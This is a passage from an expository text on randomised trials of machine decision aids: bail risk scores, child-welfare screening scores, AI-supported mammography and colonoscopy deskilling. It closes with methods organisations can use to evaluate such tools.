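The bail study could not show whether the scores helped the judges, because all of them had the scores. A randomised trial can show whether machine input helps the people who use it (augmentation). Chance alone decides which cases come with the input, so the two groups of cases are otherwise alike, and any difference in results too large to be luck must come from the input.

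A randomised trial of machine input does not settle whether the machine would do better alone. Law or ethics usually rules out letting the machine decide a group of cases by itself, so researchers have to infer its results from cases that people decided. This again raises the problem of selective outcomes, because people's decisions affect which outcomes researchers can observe.

### A judge with and without a risk score

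*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the arrested person without a deposit or requires cash bail. A computer program uses roughly ten facts about the person's age and criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. In the trial, the judge saw the ratings and the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

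They judge each decision by what the person would do if released without bail. Releasing someone who then misses court is a false negative, and requiring bail from someone who would have come to court anyway is a false positive. The figures below are invented, with 1,000 cases in each group, but the pattern of decisions is close to the county's.

| Group | Recommendation | Released, missed court | Released, came to court | Bail required |
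|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Release | 100 | 450 | 90 |
| Judge alone | Bail | 50 | 150 | 160 |
| Judge with score | Release | 104 | 466 | 70 |
| Judge with score | Bail | 31 | 129 | 200 |

The false negatives are on record. There are 150 without the score and 135 with it, a fall of 15.

The false positives can't be counted directly, because nobody knows how many of the people on bail would have come to court without it. But random assignment makes the number of people who would come to court if released the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge released 600 such people without the score and 595 with it, so the second group must have 5 more of them on bail. False positives therefore rose by 5 and total errors fell by 10, though the total in each group is still unknown. If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, the score changes the total harm by 5ℓ −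 15, so it reduces harm only if ℓ is below 3.

The same records show roughly how the recommendation would do alone. Where it agrees with the unaided judge, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. The judge released 200 people for whom the recommendation was bail. Of these, 150 came to court and 50 did not, so following the recommendation would have meant 100 more errors. The judge also required bail from 90 people for whom the recommendation was release. Releasing them would have meant 90 fewer errors if all of them would have come to court, and 90 more if none would have. Overall, the recommendation alone would have made between 10 and 190 more errors than the judge.

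The other group narrows this range. With the score, the judge released 20 more of the people recommended for release, and 4 more missed court while 16 more attended. So at least 4 of the 90 would have missed court if released, and at least 16 would have attended. The number of extra errors is therefore between 18 and 158.

In the real data, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the score changed some decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors. The recommendation alone would have produced clearly more false positives than the judge. For missed court dates, the judge was the better choice if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crime, the judge was the better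 choice if a needless bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have long overtaken, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

This result may be compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, because they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. In Dane County, the recommendation was bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge required it in about 25%. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so by that measure nearly every extra bail order counts as an error. The score could rank people by risk better than the judge does and still do worse in this comparison because the county's formula sets too strict a cut-off.

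The trial may also understate the score's effect on the judge's decisions. A judge who sees the score in half of the cases may learn from it and decide the other half differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make such carry-over less likely. Still, Dyevre (2026) reviews evidence from other courts in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

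### Social workers with and without a risk score

A score did seem to help in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and send an investigator in about 30% of cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose the households for which teams could see a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It drew on several hundred facts, mainly about the household's past contact with the agency, and the teams could look up nearly all of them. It did not use the new allegation, which only the teams had.

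The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, such as admissions for injuries and emergency visits that better care could have prevented. These records exist whether or not anyone investigated the family, so the researchers could also see what happened to children whose families the teams had not investigated.

With the score, the teams investigated no more families than before, but a combined index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison. They detected no effect on new reports to the agency or on foster care placements, but the trial was too small to detect even a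 large effect on placements. The score probably prevented some harm, but the evidence is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a second trial could well find a smaller benefit.

The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as before, but chose better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children the teams chose not to investigate came to less harm later.

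The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. Teams that could see it were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior", which place an allegation in the family's history. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills think that the score spared teams from piecing together a family's past, which left them more attention for the present allegation. This resembles the hiring manager in the limited-attention model, who is given one fact and can concentrate on the other. But the notes vary in quality, and Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to think about family history.

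No group of cases followed the score alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead calculated a best case for the score. They took the children whose teams had no score and supposed that the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. For children outside that 30% whom the teams had investigated, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. For children in the 30% whom the teams had not investigated, they assumed that an investigation would have reduced harm by a fixed amount, and they tried a range of amounts. Teams with the score did better than this best case unless the assumed reduction was implausibly large, but the difference could be due to chance.

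Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with the score outperformed both teams without it and the score alone. The trial supports the comparison with teams without the score. Their conclusion that teams with the score beat the score alone is plausible, because the assumptions favoured the score, but unproven.

Following the score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. Teams that saw the score investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, while teams that didn't see it investigated them far more often. This last result is based on few cases, since the trial included only about 170 Black children.

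It is hard to say why a score helped here and not in Dane County. The Colorado score condensed several hundred facts, compared with about ten in Dane County, so it may have saved more searching. The Dane County data also come from one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, while about 170 social workers took part in Colorado.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with an AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

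The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers in the images. The figures below for cancers found and workload are from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and those for false positives are from the Australian doctors' college RACGP.

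| | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| False positives | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | | 44% lower |

*Interval cancers* are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They reveal mistakes among women who were not called back. The researchers aimed to show that the AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal, but the fall could be due to chance.

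The researchers calculated sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found. With the AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screening rounds. The rest of the extra cancers may be dangerous ones that screening would otherwise have caught a round later, or slow ones that would never have caused trouble. Sensitivity rises in either case, so its rise doesn't show which kind they were. The position paper favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the women's next screening round would help to settle this.

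MASAI tested the AI's tasks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The saving in work must come mostly from sorting examinations into single and double reading. Having one radiologist read every examination would have halved the number of readings, so a 44% reduction means that most women had a single reader. Removing a reader is unlikely to find more cancers, so the extra cancers were probably found because the AI marked suspicious areas, or because radiologists looked harder at examinations that they knew had a high score. A trial with a third group, in which the AI sorted the examinations but marked nothing, could separate these effects.

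In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader instead of sorting cases. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Three readings worked better than the usual two. This arrangement keeps the human judgements independent but saves no reading time.

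In November 2026 England launched a larger trial, EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes it as a £10 million programme involving nearly 700,000 women over three years. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

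### Whether people get worse without the machine

A trial that compares people with and without a machine assumes that their unaided skill stays the same. A study of four Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raised doubts about this. The centres introduced an AI that points out polyps during the examination, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

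This was an observational comparison of two periods, so other changes could explain the drop. Zhou notes that the patients differed, that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear how patients came to be in the second group. However, one known difference should have raised the detection rate, because the second group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

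van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that something changed but call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on a machine to spot polyps practise spotting less and turn their attention to other parts of the job. This becomes dangerous when the machine fails or is unavailable, so they recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their published reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and his co-authors say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

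A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
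| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after it was removed. But the inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and the trial had no comparison group that never used the AI.

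The two studies also examined different situations. The Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the AI. If so, hospitals that use AI on most days would still have reason for concern, because their doctors may perform worse on days when it breaks down, even if they would recover within months of giving it up.

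### How an organisation could test its own machine

A hospital, court or employer that already uses a machine can learn a lot about it by randomly withholding its advice, recording people's own judgements before they see it, and checking some of the cases where nobody acted.

Withholding the machine's advice in a random share of cases shows whether it improves decisions. The main drawback is that such a trial needs many cases when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, a screening programme would need about 45,000 women in each group. Withholding the advice is easier to justify ethically while nobody knows whether it helps, because neither group is at an obvious disadvantage. Once there is good evidence that it helps, withholding it means knowingly giving some people worse care. An organisation that intends to use the machine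 everywhere can instead introduce it at its sites in random order and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting.

Comparing the same staff with and without the machine may also misstate its benefit. Budzyń et al. argue that doctors who have come to rely on AI may do worse without it than doctors who never had it, which would exaggerate the benefit. Staff could also apply what they learn from the machine to cases without it, which would hide some of the benefit. Assigning whole sites to either condition avoids both problems but requires many more sites.

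Recording the person's judgement before showing the machine's lets an organisation compare the two on the same cases and see which was right when they disagreed. This takes some time on every case and is unsuitable for emergencies. It also fails if people put little effort into an answer they expect to revise, as the kidney doctors who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions may have done. To address this, the organisation can ask for a first answer in every case, then show the advice in a random half without telling people beforehand which cases those are. Staff may still worry that a manager will use these records against them when they overrule a machine that turns out to be right, so the organisation should decide in advance who can see them.

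Neither step shows what was true in cases where no one acted. To find that out, the organisation has to follow up a random sample of them, which also removes the verification bias in what its staff learn. This is expensive for rare conditions. In the screening example at the start, 5 of the 860 patients whom the program did not flag had cancer, so a hospital would have to examine about 1,720 such patients to find 10 missed cancers. It can reduce the cost by checking a larger share of the doubtful cases, as long as it also checks some of the others and weights the results accordingly.

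The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI shows both the value of such checks and the limits of checking only suspicious cases. It recruited women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times as common among the women who had no scan. The AI had picked out a group in which further checks were worthwhile. But the trial gave no MRI to women with lower scores, so it can't show how many cancers both the radiologists and the AI missed.

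The follow-up must also be acceptable to the person concerned. A hospital can offer an extra scan, or wait and search a cancer registry, but it should not order a biopsy for someone whom the doctor and the program both classify as healthy. A court can't release a defendant it believes is dangerous just to test a score, so it has to rely instead on comparisons between lenient and strict judges, or on bounds like those Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated.
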